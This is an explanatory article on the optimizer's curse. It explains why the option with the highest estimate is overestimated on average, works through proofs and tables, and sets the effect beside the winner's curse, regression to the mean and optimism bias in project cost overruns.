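# The optimizer's curse: why the option that looks best is overestimated on average

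## Options, estimates and errors

The optimizer's curse arises when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates as a group are neither too high nor too low. James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It can affect a company comparing investments or a computer program that scores thousands of plans and keeps the top-scoring one.

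Smith and Winkler open with an executive whose analysts recommend an innovative investment. They say it has risks but a large positive expected net present value, meaning that, averaged over the possible outcomes and converted into today's money, it should bring in much more than it costs. The analysis looks fair to her, but earlier recommendations of this kind disappointed, and she still has doubts. Smith and Winkler ask whether she is right to doubt. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the same question with a philanthropist, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who receives a complex analysis concluding that a project to reduce existential risk from AI has astronomical expected value.

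People usually doubt an estimate because they think somebody is exaggerating or doesn't know the job. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) cites a 1987 survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 companies, in which 80% thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Of these officers, 37% thought the exaggeration was intentional and 36% blamed inexperience. The survey recorded opinions, so it doesn't measure how many forecasts were actually too high, but it does show what experienced people believe causes the problem. If the executive's analysts are honest and competent, neither explanation applies, and she needs some other reason to lower their estimate.

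### Three projects

Suppose that she can fund one of three projects. The numbers below are invented, in millions of dollars.

| Option | True value (μ) | Estimate (V) | Error (V − μ) | Error size (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit of an existing plant | 8 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| New warehouse | 10 | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| Innovative investment | 9 | 12 | +3 | 4 |

An *option* is one of the alternatives she chooses among. Its *true value* is what it is worth on average if she chooses it, and its *estimate* is the value her analysts assign to it. The *error* is the estimate minus the true value, so it is positive when the analysts overestimate the option. She sees the estimates, and perhaps some indication of the size of the errors, but never the true values or the errors themselves. The three errors in the table add up to zero, so the analysts have not been optimistic overall. But if she chooses the option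 with the highest estimate, she will pick the innovative investment and expect 12 when its true value is 9.

"Worth on average" here means *expected value*, the sum of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Choice and the Relative Pleasure of Consequences*, a 2000 article on the psychology of decisions, traces the idea to eighteenth-century French nobles, who asked their court mathematicians how much to pay for gambles. The mathematicians put the fair price of a 1% chance of winning 100 francs at 1 franc, because at that price neither the gambler nor the house comes out ahead in the long run.

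Whoever buys that gamble gets either 100 francs or nothing, never 1 franc. Likewise, if the innovative investment has an even chance of earning 30 million or losing 12 million, its true value is 9 million, though it will never earn exactly that. The estimate of 12 million was 3 million too high, whether good luck brings a gain of 30 million or bad luck a loss of 12 million.

The last column of the table gives each option's *error size*, which is the *standard deviation* of its error. If a hundred equally capable teams studied the same project independently, each on the same budget, their estimates would differ because they would talk to different experts and make different simplifications. The standard deviation measures how widely such estimates scatter. It is the square root of the average squared distance between each estimate and the average estimate. A plant refit is a familiar kind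 of job, so most teams would estimate its true value to within about a million dollars. For the innovative investment, an error of 4 million is not unusual.

Many calculations about the optimizer's curse assume that errors follow a *normal distribution*, or bell curve. The curve is symmetrical, and its mean (the average, at the center) and standard deviation describe it completely. About 68% of draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. A draw lands more than one standard deviation above the mean about one time in six, more than two about one time in 44, and more than three about one time in 740. So if errors are normal and the innovative investment is truly worth 9 million, about one team in six would report more than 13 million. Real errors may not follow a normal distribution, and very large ones can be much more common than they would be under it.

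### What honest analysts can promise

Pharmaceutical Executive, a drug industry trade magazine, uses archery to distinguish bias from scatter. If a bow's sights are off, even a steady archer will have a bias, such as a tight cluster of arrows to the right of the bullseye. An archer with good sights and an unsteady hand will scatter arrows all around the bullseye, without bias, even though hardly any hit the center. The magazine compares forecasts for drugs that have just finished mid-stage trials to the scattered arrows, because forecasters have to predict safety, efficacy, competition and regulation years ahead.

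The executive's analysts are like the archer with good sights. The technical term for their estimates is *conditionally unbiased*: for an option of given true value, the average of the estimates it could receive equals that value. In symbols, with n options,

E[Vᵢ | μ₁, …, μₙ] = μᵢ for every option i,

where E stands for the expected value and the bar means "given". The hundred teams' estimates of the innovative investment would average about 9 million. Any one team may be far out, but it is as easy to be far out on the low side as on the high side if the errors are symmetrical.

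An unbiased estimate is right on average when the true value is fixed and the estimate varies. But an executive sees only the estimates and has to infer the true values. Suppose that a company has a hundred projects, each worth exactly 9 million, and that the errors in their estimates are normal with a standard deviation of 4 million. About 23 of the projects will get estimates above 12 million by luck alone, although each is still worth 9 million and no analyst has made a mistake. A project's estimate is right on average if the executive chooses the project before seeing any figures, but too high on average if she chooses it because its estimate is high.

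Real organizations have both kinds of error at once, and the two are hard to tell apart from the outside. Cost overruns are a good example, though here the option to worry about is the one that looks cheapest, because a low estimate makes it more attractive. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, cite figures showing overruns in 90% of large transport projects worldwide, averaging 27.6%. Researchers have usually attributed such overruns to overoptimism, or to promoters who quote low figures to win approval. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö tried to measure how much came from bias and how much from selection, using 5,610 decisions on transport infrastructure made between 2000 and 2014, each with between 1 and 33 alternatives. They attribute only about 24% of the total overrun of $2.77 billion to systematic bias, and the rest to selection.

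That split is inferred, because nobody knows what the rejected alternatives would have cost. The two researchers built a statistical model of true and estimated values and fit it to records with most of the outcomes missing. A different model could give a different percentage. They also show that an analyst who compares estimates with outcomes for the chosen projects alone will tend to blame the estimators for disappointment caused by selection. If their figure is roughly right, training forecasters or penalizing them for overruns would leave most of the disappointment in place.

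So the executive can have good reason to doubt the figure without having any reason to doubt her analysts.

### What "true value" can mean

It may seem odd to speak of the true value of an investment nobody has made yet. When a tape measure gets a table's length slightly wrong, the error is the difference between the reading and the table's true length. An investment's expected value depends on probabilities, which in a one-off decision are partly somebody's judgment, so it is less clear what an estimate of that value should be compared with.

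Smith and Winkler define an option's true value as the expected value that analysts would arrive at with unlimited time, money and computing power (reproduced in Ben-Haim, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, 2019). It can also be an expected *utility*, which accounts for the decision maker's attitude to risk. The estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting project, while working out the true value might cost millions.

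They credit the spirit of this definition to James Matheson, who in 1968 wrote of probabilities and values "given by a complete analysis". Matheson's paper, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, gives the example of a company that has to choose a bid for a job without knowing what the job will cost it to perform. Deciding straight away has an expected value of $281,250. A complete analysis would raise this to $284,722 but costs $3,000, which leaves $281,722. A rough simulation with only three random samples raises it to $283,520 and costs $1,450, which leaves $282,070, more than the complete analysis does.

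In this example, a sensible company forgoes the complete analysis and accepts some error because removing it would cost more than it is worth, so such an error isn't a sign of sloppy work. A complete analysis would give the company the best probabilities that analysis can supply, but would leave it uncertain about the cost. Matheson calls finding out the uncertain quantity itself "clairvoyance", which the company could achieve by building a prototype for $20,000. Clairvoyance would raise the expected value further, to $291,667.

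Tani (1978), in *A Perspective on Modeling in Decision Analysis*, objected to the word "true" and wanted to judge an analysis by the "authenticity" of its probabilities. As Smith and Winkler relate his objection, the value in question is subjective and depends on what the decision maker knows. Two executives with different information could each commission a complete analysis of the same project and get different answers, and it would be strange to call both true. Tani regarded models as expressions of a person's uncertainty, not as objective descriptions of the world. Smith and Winkler kept "true", which they considered natural and standard, and pointed out that the statistician Dennis Lindley had used it with Amos Tversky and Rex Brown in 1979 and alone in 1986.

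This makes very little difference to the mathematics. Tani himself held that limited budgets force analysts to use approximations, and that these misstate the probabilities of different profits. His account therefore includes both a benchmark and an error, which is all that the argument for the optimizer's curse requires. The benchmark could just as well be called "authentic value".

The objection has more force when estimates are compared with what actually happened. A complete analysis based on mistaken beliefs will produce a mistaken value. If everyone in an industry is wrong about future demand, projects will fall short of their estimates on average, even with unlimited computing power and only one option to consider. The optimizer's curse would not be the cause of that disappointment. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö avoid this difficulty by defining the true value as what an alternative would yield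 if implemented. That definition suits their data because the cost of a finished road can be looked up. The two definitions agree on average so long as the probabilities in the complete analysis match how often events actually occur.

Smith and Winkler treat the outcome of a decision as a random draw whose average is the true value. A single outcome therefore does not reveal the true value, just as one play of a gamble does not reveal its fair price. Over many decisions the luck should average out, and the average gap between outcomes and estimates should approach the average gap between true values and estimates. The executive could learn almost nothing from one disappointing project, but the long run of them she remembers is evidence that the estimates were too high.

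### From Brown to Smith and Winkler

K. C. Brown described the effect in 1974, before it was called the optimizer's curse, in a two-page note in the *Journal of Finance* on the "apparent bias" of revenue estimates for capital investments. As Rasmusen summarizes the point, companies do not adopt projects with low estimates, so the estimates for the projects they do adopt will look overoptimistic. Brown's explanation of this pattern in company records did not require anyone to have forecast badly. Three oil-company engineers had described a closely related effect in auctions in 1971. In papers published in 1978 and 1987, Edward Miller drew on the observation to advise managers to lean deliberately toward caution when they budget for investments.

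In 1984, J. Richard Harrison and James March named the gap between outcome and estimate *postdecision surprise*. It is positive when a choice turns out better than its estimate and negative when worse. They wrote about decision making in general, whereas Brown had written about capital budgets, and they treated disappointment as an expected result of the way people choose.

In 1992 Rasmusen used the same reasoning to defend managers against the charge that they are too timid about new ideas. In his model, a boss who demands that an innovation look clearly better than current practice can be maximizing profits. He adds that managers can learn the right degree of caution as a rule of thumb without understanding why it works. They may even explain it wrongly, for instance by supposing that their staff get attached to the projects they research. The executive with her vague doubt could be in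 this position.

Smith and Winkler added a general treatment and the name in 2006. They proved that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average for any set of conditionally unbiased estimates, calculated how large the disappointment can be, and proposed a remedy that combines each estimate with prior expectations using Bayes' rule. They also argued that their own field had not properly understood or appreciated the problem. In a blog post titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls that he and his coauthors published an article a year after theirs that overlapped with it a lot and also used Bayesian methods. He counts three citations to his article in 20 years, and thinks its title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", may be part of the reason.

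## Why the best-looking option is overestimated

In the example, all hundred projects were worth 9 million, so the highest estimates could only come from lucky errors. Real options differ in value, and a high estimate often does belong to a good one. Smith and Winkler's theorem shows that, whatever the true values are, the option with the highest estimate is still on average worth no more than its estimate, and almost always less.

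### The theorem and its proof

Write i* for the option with the highest estimate. If the estimates are conditionally unbiased, then

E[V(i*) − μ(i*)] ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the *expected disappointment*, the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. This average covers all the errors the analysts might have made, with the true values held fixed.

Which option wins depends on the errors, so i* can be a different option in different runs of the analysis. The proof therefore compares the winner with an option that doesn't depend on the errors at all, namely the truly best one. Call it b. Ben-Haim and modsimopt's *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) both give the argument in a few lines:

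1. The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate of b, because the executive picks the highest estimate.
2. The estimate of b averages μ(b), because it is unbiased. So the winning estimate averages at least μ(b).
3. No option is worth more than b, so μ(b) is at least the true value of whatever she picked.

In symbols, E[V(i*)] ≥ E[V(b)] = μ(b) ≥ E[μ(i*)].

The errors don't have to be normal, independent or equal in size. Only the estimate of b has to be unbiased, so the result would hold even if the analysts underrated every other option.

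If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the disappointment grows by that amount, but the same option still ranks first. Arbuzov (2026) notes in *Decision System Engineering* that a judge's bias that raises every AI model's score equally cannot change which model comes first on a leaderboard.

### Disappointment is at least as large as regret

Step 3 of the proof throws something away. The difference μ(b) − μ(i*) is the *regret*, meaning the value the executive loses by not choosing the best option. Since the winning estimate averages at least μ(b), subtracting the average true value of her choice from both gives a stronger result:

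E[V(i*) − μ(i*)] ≥ E[μ(b) − μ(i*)].

Expected disappointment is at least as large as expected regret. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive the exact relationship for companies that test several versions of a product on randomly assigned customers and then adopt the most successful version. In every single decision,

disappointment = (winning estimate − best true value) + regret.

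In the executive's table of three projects, the innovative investment has the highest estimate, 12, so she chooses it, but its true value is 9. The best project is the warehouse, which is worth 10. Her disappointment is 3, the difference between the estimate and the true value of the project she chose. Of this, 2 is the amount by which the estimate exceeds the best true value, and 1 is her regret, the value she lost by not choosing the warehouse.

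The part in parentheses is never negative on average, though it can be in a particular decision, for instance if all the estimates happen to come out low. Berman and colleagues show this with Jensen's inequality, under which the average of a *convex* (upward-curving) function is at least the function's value at the average. The maximum is a convex function, so the average of the highest estimate is at least the highest of the average estimates, which is the best true value.

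If a company's estimates are unbiased and its chosen projects fall short of those estimates by 3 million on average, the bound implies that picking the wrong projects costs it at most 3 million on average. The cost may be much lower. If it chooses among a hundred identical projects, for example, no choice is wrong, so regret is zero however large the disappointment.

Expected disappointment is zero only if the truly best option is certain to have the highest estimate. That can happen when errors are limited in size. If no estimate is off by more than 1 million and the best project is worth over 2 million more than any other, it always has the highest estimate, and that estimate is right on average. modsimopt gives the condition as certainty of choosing correctly, which works when a single option is best but not when several tie. With independent normal errors, no lead is large enough to make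 the ranking certain, so expected disappointment is always above zero, though it may be tiny.

### How the number of options matters

The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect. Smith and Winkler illustrate it with three options that are all worth exactly zero, whose estimates have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Since the chosen option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

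The 0.85 follows from the average gap between two such draws, which is 1.128 ignoring sign. Three draws have three gaps between them. The widest equals the sum of the other two, so all three add up to twice the distance from lowest to highest. Since the three gaps total 3 × 1.128 on average, that distance averages half as much, or 1.69. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) obtains the same figure by numerical integration. Because the normal curve is symmetrical, the highest draw is on average as far above zero as the lowest is below it, so its average is half of 1.69, or 0.85.

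The winner isn't overestimated every time. One time in eight, all three errors are negative, and even the highest estimate is too low.

Adding the same amount to every option's true value doesn't change the expected disappointment, and doubling the standard deviation of the errors doubles it. So for any three equally good options with independent normal errors of the same standard deviation, the expected disappointment is 85% of that standard deviation. If the executive had three projects worth 9 million each, and the errors had a standard deviation of 4 million, the highest estimate would average about 12.4 million.

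The more options there are, the more likely it is that at least one is greatly overestimated by chance. The middle column of this table comes from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which compares ways of computing the average of the largest of N standard normal draws.

| Number of options (N) | Expected maximum | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
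| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 6.79 |

For the hundred projects worth 9 million each, with estimation errors of 4 million, the highest estimate would average about 19 million, more than twice what the project is worth. The overestimate grows with the number of options, but the growth soon slows. Going from 10 options to 100 raises it by about the size of one error, while going from 100 to 10 billion raises it by only about four times that size.

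The typical winner's error grows slowly with the number of options because the normal curve falls away so steeply. The largest of N draws tends to land near the point that only one draw in N exceeds. Multiplying the number of options by about 17 moves the typical winner's error from two standard deviations to three, and multiplying it by another 43 moves the error to four. The height of the curve at distance x from the mean is proportional to e^(−x²/2), and setting that factor equal to 1/N gives x = √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm.

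As the table shows, this formula gives values that are too high, especially for short lists. It is an upper limit, and *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) contains a short proof. Let M be the largest of N normal errors, each with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let t be any positive number.

1. The quantity e^(tM) is one of the N quantities e^(tX), one for each error X, so it can't exceed their sum.
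2. For a normal error, e^(tX) averages e^(t²σ²/2). So e^(tM) averages at most N·e^(t²σ²/2).
3. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality e^(t·E[M]) is no larger than that average either.
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N).

The derivation does not assume that the errors are independent. For independent errors, *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random networks, uses a sharper formula that subtracts roughly (ln ln N + 1.38)/√(8 ln N) from √(2 ln N). For 100 options, this lowers the result from 3.03 to 2.56, close to the exact value of 2.51.

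Improving the estimates therefore reduces disappointment more than shortening the list does. Cutting a hundred equally good options to ten lowers the disappointment by about 39%, whereas halving the error size lowers it by half and keeps every option available. This comparison assumes that the errors are normally distributed. If very large errors are much more common, the winner's error can grow far faster as the list gets longer.

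### When the options really differ

Smith and Winkler note that options with equal true values are in a sense the worst case, because the winner's lead is then entirely error. If one option is much better than the rest, it will usually win whatever its error, so its estimate is inflated only slightly on average. To show this, they take three options worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with errors of size 1, and increase the separation Δ.

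The results printed in 2006 were wrong. After Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out the error, Smith and Winkler (2007) published new figures in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*. Some of those figures appear below.

| Separation (Δ) | Chance of picking the best option | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
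| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 1.6 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Disappointment still falls as the options move apart, but much more slowly than the paper suggested. A separation of one error size removes little more than a third of the effect, whereas the 2006 figures implied about three quarters. A separation of two error sizes leaves a quarter of the effect. Ben-Haim still reproduces the old figures in lecture notes dated 2019.

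The regret bound alone shows that the printed figures can't be right. At a separation of 1, the executive picks a wrong option 27% of the time and loses at least 1 whenever she does, so her average regret is at least 0.27. Her expected disappointment can't be smaller than her average regret, but the paper gave it as 0.22.

Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to their simulation model without describing it further. The simulation seems to have left out the regret, since the printed numbers match the difference between the winning estimate and the true value of the best option, as if the decision maker had always chosen that option. At a separation of 1, the winning estimate averages 1.22, which is 0.22 above the best true value. But the option she actually picks is worth only 0.68 on average, so the corrected figure is 1.22 − 0.68 = 0.54.

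Differences in the options' true values reduce the overestimate, but it can still be large when there are many options. Arbuzov gives a formula for options whose true values follow a normal distribution. The overestimate for equally good options is multiplied by √(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in the estimates that comes from real differences. If the true values of a hundred options have the same standard deviation as the errors, λ is one half, and the winner's overestimate is 1.77 standard deviations of the error, down from 2.51 for equally good options. Even if the true values have three times the standard deviation of the errors, the overestimate is still 0.79, almost as much as for three equally good options.

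### Errors that the options share

So far the errors have been independent, but one study often uses the same inputs for several options. In Smith and Winkler's examples, rival strategies for a research project may all depend on one estimate of the probability of technical success, and rival plans for an oil field share an estimate of how much oil is in the ground.

In one illustration, two options have equal true values. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount, say 1 million.

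- If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. The winner is then 1 million too high in three cases out of four and 1 million too low in the fourth, for an average overestimate of half a million.
- If the two errors are always the same, the winner is too high half the time and too low half the time, and there is no overestimate on average.
- If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high, and it always wins. The average overestimate is the full million.

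An error that raises or lowers every estimate equally doesn't affect which option looks best, so choosing the highest estimate can't select for it. Only the part of the error specific to each option causes the curse. If the options are equally good and share a fraction ρ of the error variance, the expected disappointment is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In the example of a hundred projects, it would fall from 10 million to about 7 million if half the variance were shared, and to about 3 million if 90% were.

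Errors that tend to go in opposite directions increase the overestimate, but only when there are few options, because a hundred errors can't all be opposed to one another the way two can. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* notes that when there are many normally distributed errors, independent errors produce nearly the largest overestimate.

Sharing an error across options removes the average overestimate but doesn't make any individual estimate more accurate. A shared input can also cause errors of different sizes. If analysts overrate the probability of technical success by 10 percentage points, the estimate for a strategy that would earn 100 million if it succeeded rises by 10 million, while the estimate for one that would earn 50 million rises by only 5 million. The extra 5 million acts just like an error specific to the larger strategy.

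The executive may also have the option of doing nothing, whose value she knows. Suppose her estimates for all the projects depend on one forecast of the oil price. If the forecast is too high, every project looks attractive and she invests, but if it is too low, she may turn them all down. She will therefore tend to fund projects when the forecast is too high, even though all the projects share the error.

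Errors that several *judges* share about one option affect only that option's score, and averaging more judges doesn't remove them. Arbuzov calculates the effect for a leaderboard of 20 equally good AI models scored by AI judges. Each judgment contains random noise of size 1, and each judge also has a lasting bias of size 0.5 for or against each model. If the judges' biases are unrelated, averaging ten judges cuts the winner's overestimate to about a third of what one judge would produce. If their biases have a correlation of 0.9, ten judges cut it only to about half, and no number of additional judges would bring it below 43%.

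### Searching without a list

Many choices are made by improving one option in small steps rather than by comparing a list of options. An engineer might set the dimensions of a machine this way, or a computer program might adjust thousands of numbers in a plan. A common method is *gradient ascent*, in which the program works out which small change would raise the estimate fastest, makes that change, and repeats until no small change raises it further. The curse can still apply, even though the program may look at only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

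Suppose the executive can vary the size of the new warehouse, which is worth 10 million at the best size. If its size differs from the best by x thousand square meters, its true value is 10 − x² million. Her analysts don't know exactly how demand depends on size, and their error is either +2x or −2x million, with equal probability. The two errors average zero for any given size, so the estimates are conditionally unbiased.

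If the error is +2x, the estimate is 10 − x² + 2x. The program climbs to x = 1, where the estimate is 11 million and the true value is 9 million. If the error is −2x, it climbs to x = −1, where the estimate and true value are the same as before. Either way, it moves toward the side where the estimate is too high. It follows the slope of the estimate, which is the slope of the true value plus the slope of the error, and it cannot separate the two. At the best size the true value is flat, so if the program starts there, only the error determines its first step.

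The disappointment is always 2 million here, of which 1 million is regret. The theorem still applies, because its proof doesn't depend on the number of options. It requires only that the estimate at the end of the search be at least as high as the estimate of the truly best option. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) also uses Jensen's inequality to argue that when a decision is chosen to minimize an estimated cost, that estimate is, on average, below the decision's true cost.

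Gradient ascent can get stuck on a minor peak, and the proof fails if the best option lies elsewhere and has a higher estimate than that peak. Even then, the program has followed upward errors along its path. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals, describes such a search as implicitly selecting from a large space, following upward errors and amplifying them. It adds that the problem gets worse as the space grows.

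In the warehouse example, the disappointment, or the gap between a design's estimated and true value, grows with the number of features the program can adjust. Suppose there are five, such as size, height and number of loading bays, and the analysts make an independent error of the same kind about each. The program will then find a design with an estimated value of 15 million and a true value of 5 million. Each additional feature adds 2 million to the disappointment. With a list of equally good options, going from three to ten adds only 0.7 of an error size.

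The apparent gain from such a search can be entirely error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which every possible decision rule has a true gain of zero, but the rule that looks best according to a model fitted to data has a positive estimated gain.

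## The winner's curse, regression to the mean and Goodhart's law

People often confuse the optimizer's curse with several other explanations for why results fall short of expectations. These overlap with it, but each also covers cases that it does not.

### Many bidders, one item

The term *winner's curse* comes from the oil industry. In the early 1960s, Atlantic Refining won virtually every drilling lease it bid on at a government sale in the Gulf of Mexico, and its budget suffered for a couple of years. According to AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, managers asked the company's researchers how to avoid a repeat. Ed Capen, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell published their answer in 1971 and coined the name.

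Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, illustrates the reasoning with companies bidding for a tract of seabed that is worth the same to all of them. Each company's experts estimate the tract's value, and the estimates are right on average, though some are far too high and others far too low. Companies with high estimates tend to bid more, so the winner has probably overestimated the value. The winner may pay more than the tract is worth or, in a milder version of the curse, make a smaller profit than its experts predicted.

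The arithmetic of the winner's curse is the same as that of the optimizer's curse. If ten companies estimate the value of a tract worth 9 million, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 4 million, the highest estimate averages about 15 million. The same is true if one company estimates the values of ten projects worth 9 million each, with the same errors.

The two effects can still occur separately. If twenty companies each estimate and bid on the same tract, the winner has probably overestimated, but there is no optimizer's curse because no company chose among options. A company that estimates twenty tracts, can afford only one and has no rivals faces no winner's curse, but the tract with the highest estimate will disappoint on average. Real lease sales mix the two. Walls found in *Winner's curse* that many deep-water blocks in the Gulf drew only one bidder between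 2000 and 2018. On contested blocks, the winning bid since 2010 has averaged slightly more than double the second-highest.

In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. On 26% of the tracts, the winner bid at least four times as much as the runner-up. These figures show how widely the bids differed but not what the tracts were worth, so, as Thaler points out, they don't prove that anyone behaved irrationally.

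Thaler also cites two studies of Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969. One found that companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease. The other used a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, and found that they made a profit. It also calculated what each of 18 frequent bidders would have earned by scaling all its bids up or down while its rivals' bids stayed the same. Twelve of them should have bid less, and Texaco should have cut its bids to 15% of what they were.

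Experimenters can avoid this uncertainty by auctioning something whose value they know. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983), 419 business students took part in 48 auctions for jars of coins or paper clips, each jar worth $8.00. The winning bids averaged $10.01, a loss of $2.01, even though the students' estimates averaged only $5.13, well below the jars' value.

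### Why rivals' strategies matter

A company that knows about the winner's curse should bid less than its estimate, but how much less depends on its rivals. If all ten companies in the example subtract the expected overestimate of about 6 million from their estimates, the same company wins as before, and on average it pays what the tract is worth. If only one company subtracts the 6 million and the others bid their full estimates, it will win fewer than one auction in 200. Arbuzov calculates that even a bidder who knows the exact value and bids it will beat nine such rivals only about one time in 500, because all nine have to underestimate the value.

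Atlantic had this problem at a later sale. Its geologists lowered their estimated chances of finding oil, its geophysicists shrank the size of the targets, and Campbell cut the bids by about 30%, each unaware of what the others were doing. The company bought nothing. Its later strategy was to bid roughly 30% of its estimate, adjusted for competition and uncertainty. Publishing the method in 1971 gave away an advantage, but if rivals also bid less, the whole industry would pay less for its leases. Atlantic's vice president of research recognized this as "legalized collusion".

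An executive choosing among her own projects can lower her estimates without losing a project to a rival. If she cuts every estimate to 30% of its original value, the same project still ranks first.

With more bidders, a company has to bid more to win, but winning is also stronger evidence that it has overestimated the value of what it is bidding on. In experiments that Thaler describes, groups of three to five bidders typically made a profit, while groups of six or seven lost an average of 88 cents per auction. Fully rational bidders would have made $4.68. People in the larger groups bid more aggressively when they should have been more cautious.

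A buyer can suffer a form of the winner's curse with no rivals and only one option, if the seller knows more about the value of what is being sold. In another experiment by Samuelson and Bazerman, subjects made an offer for a company whose value to its current owners was equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. It would be worth 50% more to the buyer. The owners knew its value and would accept any offer that covered it. If the buyer offers $60, the owners sell only if the company is worth $60 or less to them, so its average value to them when they sell is $30. Its average value to the buyer is then $45, which is $15 less than the buyer paid. Every positive offer loses money on average, yet more than 90% of the subjects made one.

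### Regression to the mean

*Regression to the mean* is the general statistical fact behind these effects. When an imperfect measurement is far from the average, the quantity it measures tends to be closer to the average. This is because a very high estimate usually includes a positive error, and a very low one a negative error.

Suppose a company's projects are worth 9 million on average, and both their true values and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 million. Half the variance in the estimates then comes from real differences between projects. A project estimated at 10 million above the average will, on average, really be only 5 million above it, and one estimated at 10 million below will be only 5 million below.

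The optimizer's curse is the case where someone selects the highest estimate. Selecting the lowest has the opposite effect, so if the executive scraps the project with the lowest estimate, it was probably better than it looked. She is unlikely to find out, because the project won't be carried out.

A poor batch of projects shows how the two ideas differ. Suppose this company's analysts give her three estimates of 2, 4 and 5 million, and she picks the highest. Because 5 million is well below the average of 9 million, the project's true value is 7 million on average, which is more than its estimate. The optimizer's curse still holds, because it concerns the average over all the batches she might have received. In most batches the highest estimate is above 9 million, and that project's true value is on average lower than its estimate.

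Regression to the mean can also apply when there is only one option. If the analysts bring her a single project and estimate its value at 20 million, she hasn't selected it for its high estimate. She should still expect only about 14.5 million, because such projects average 9 million. She has to know that average to work this out, but the theorem behind the optimizer's curse doesn't require it.

### Optimistic analysts

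Biased forecasts also lead to disappointment, and researchers disagree about how far they explain the cost overruns of large public works. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies such projects at Oxford, wrote in 2009 that if honest mistakes caused the overruns, the forecast errors should be scattered more evenly around zero. He and his colleagues concluded that project promoters were misrepresenting the figures.

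Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, proved that this conclusion doesn't follow, because selection alone can produce the same lopsided errors in approved projects. A stricter standard for approval widens the average gap between forecasts and outcomes, but it also raises the average value of the approved projects.

To see how large the overruns from selection could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail projects proposed for Sweden's national transport plan and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones. They added random errors with no overall bias, then selected the 100 projects with the highest ratios of estimated benefit to estimated cost. With errors of about 30%, the selected projects cost about 15% more than forecast on average, and with errors of 50%, about 30% more. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from 0% to 50%,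 so selection alone could produce overruns of the size observed. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out deception.

Separating optimism from selection requires comparing estimates with true values for every option considered, including the rejected ones. If the optimizer's curse is the only cause of overestimation, the errors average zero over the whole set, even though the chosen option tends to be overestimated. If the analysts are optimistic, the average error over the whole set is positive.

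In the executive's table of three projects, the errors were −1, −2 and +3 million, which average zero. If her analysts had also added 2 million to every estimate, the errors would be +1, 0 and +5 million. Of the winner's 5 million error, 2 million (the average error) would come from optimism and 3 million from selection. With only three projects, luck could easily produce an average error of 2 million, so a real test for optimism needs many more.

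Bazerman and Samuelson's auctions pass this test, because the researchers knew what each jar was worth and had collected the losers' estimates too. An oil company can sometimes apply the test, since a rival may drill the tracts it lost. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper, quotes Capen, Clapp and Campbell making the same comparison. They explain that a company's estimates can be right on average for the tracts it bids on and still be too high for those it wins.

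Governments usually can't make this comparison, because nobody knows what an unbuilt bridge would have cost. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) gathered records of 2,062 public projects in 104 countries. Average cost overruns ranged from 24% for roads to 85% for dams, and they concluded that bias was the main problem. They emphasize that costs exceeded estimates on average in all eight types of project, but selection could also produce that pattern. They acknowledge that honest forecasts would look biased if governments built only the projects that seemed favorable on paper, and that statistics sometimes can't correct for this. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's low estimate of the share due to bias depends on a model of the missing outcomes, so the size of that share is still unsettled.

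Even a list that includes rejected projects may be incomplete. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that a full appraisal is expensive, so a project that gets one has usually passed earlier screening. If the final estimates reuse figures from that screening, they can be too favorable on average for the whole shortlist, even if the analysts are honest. Anyone relying on the test would then mistake the effect of selection for optimism.

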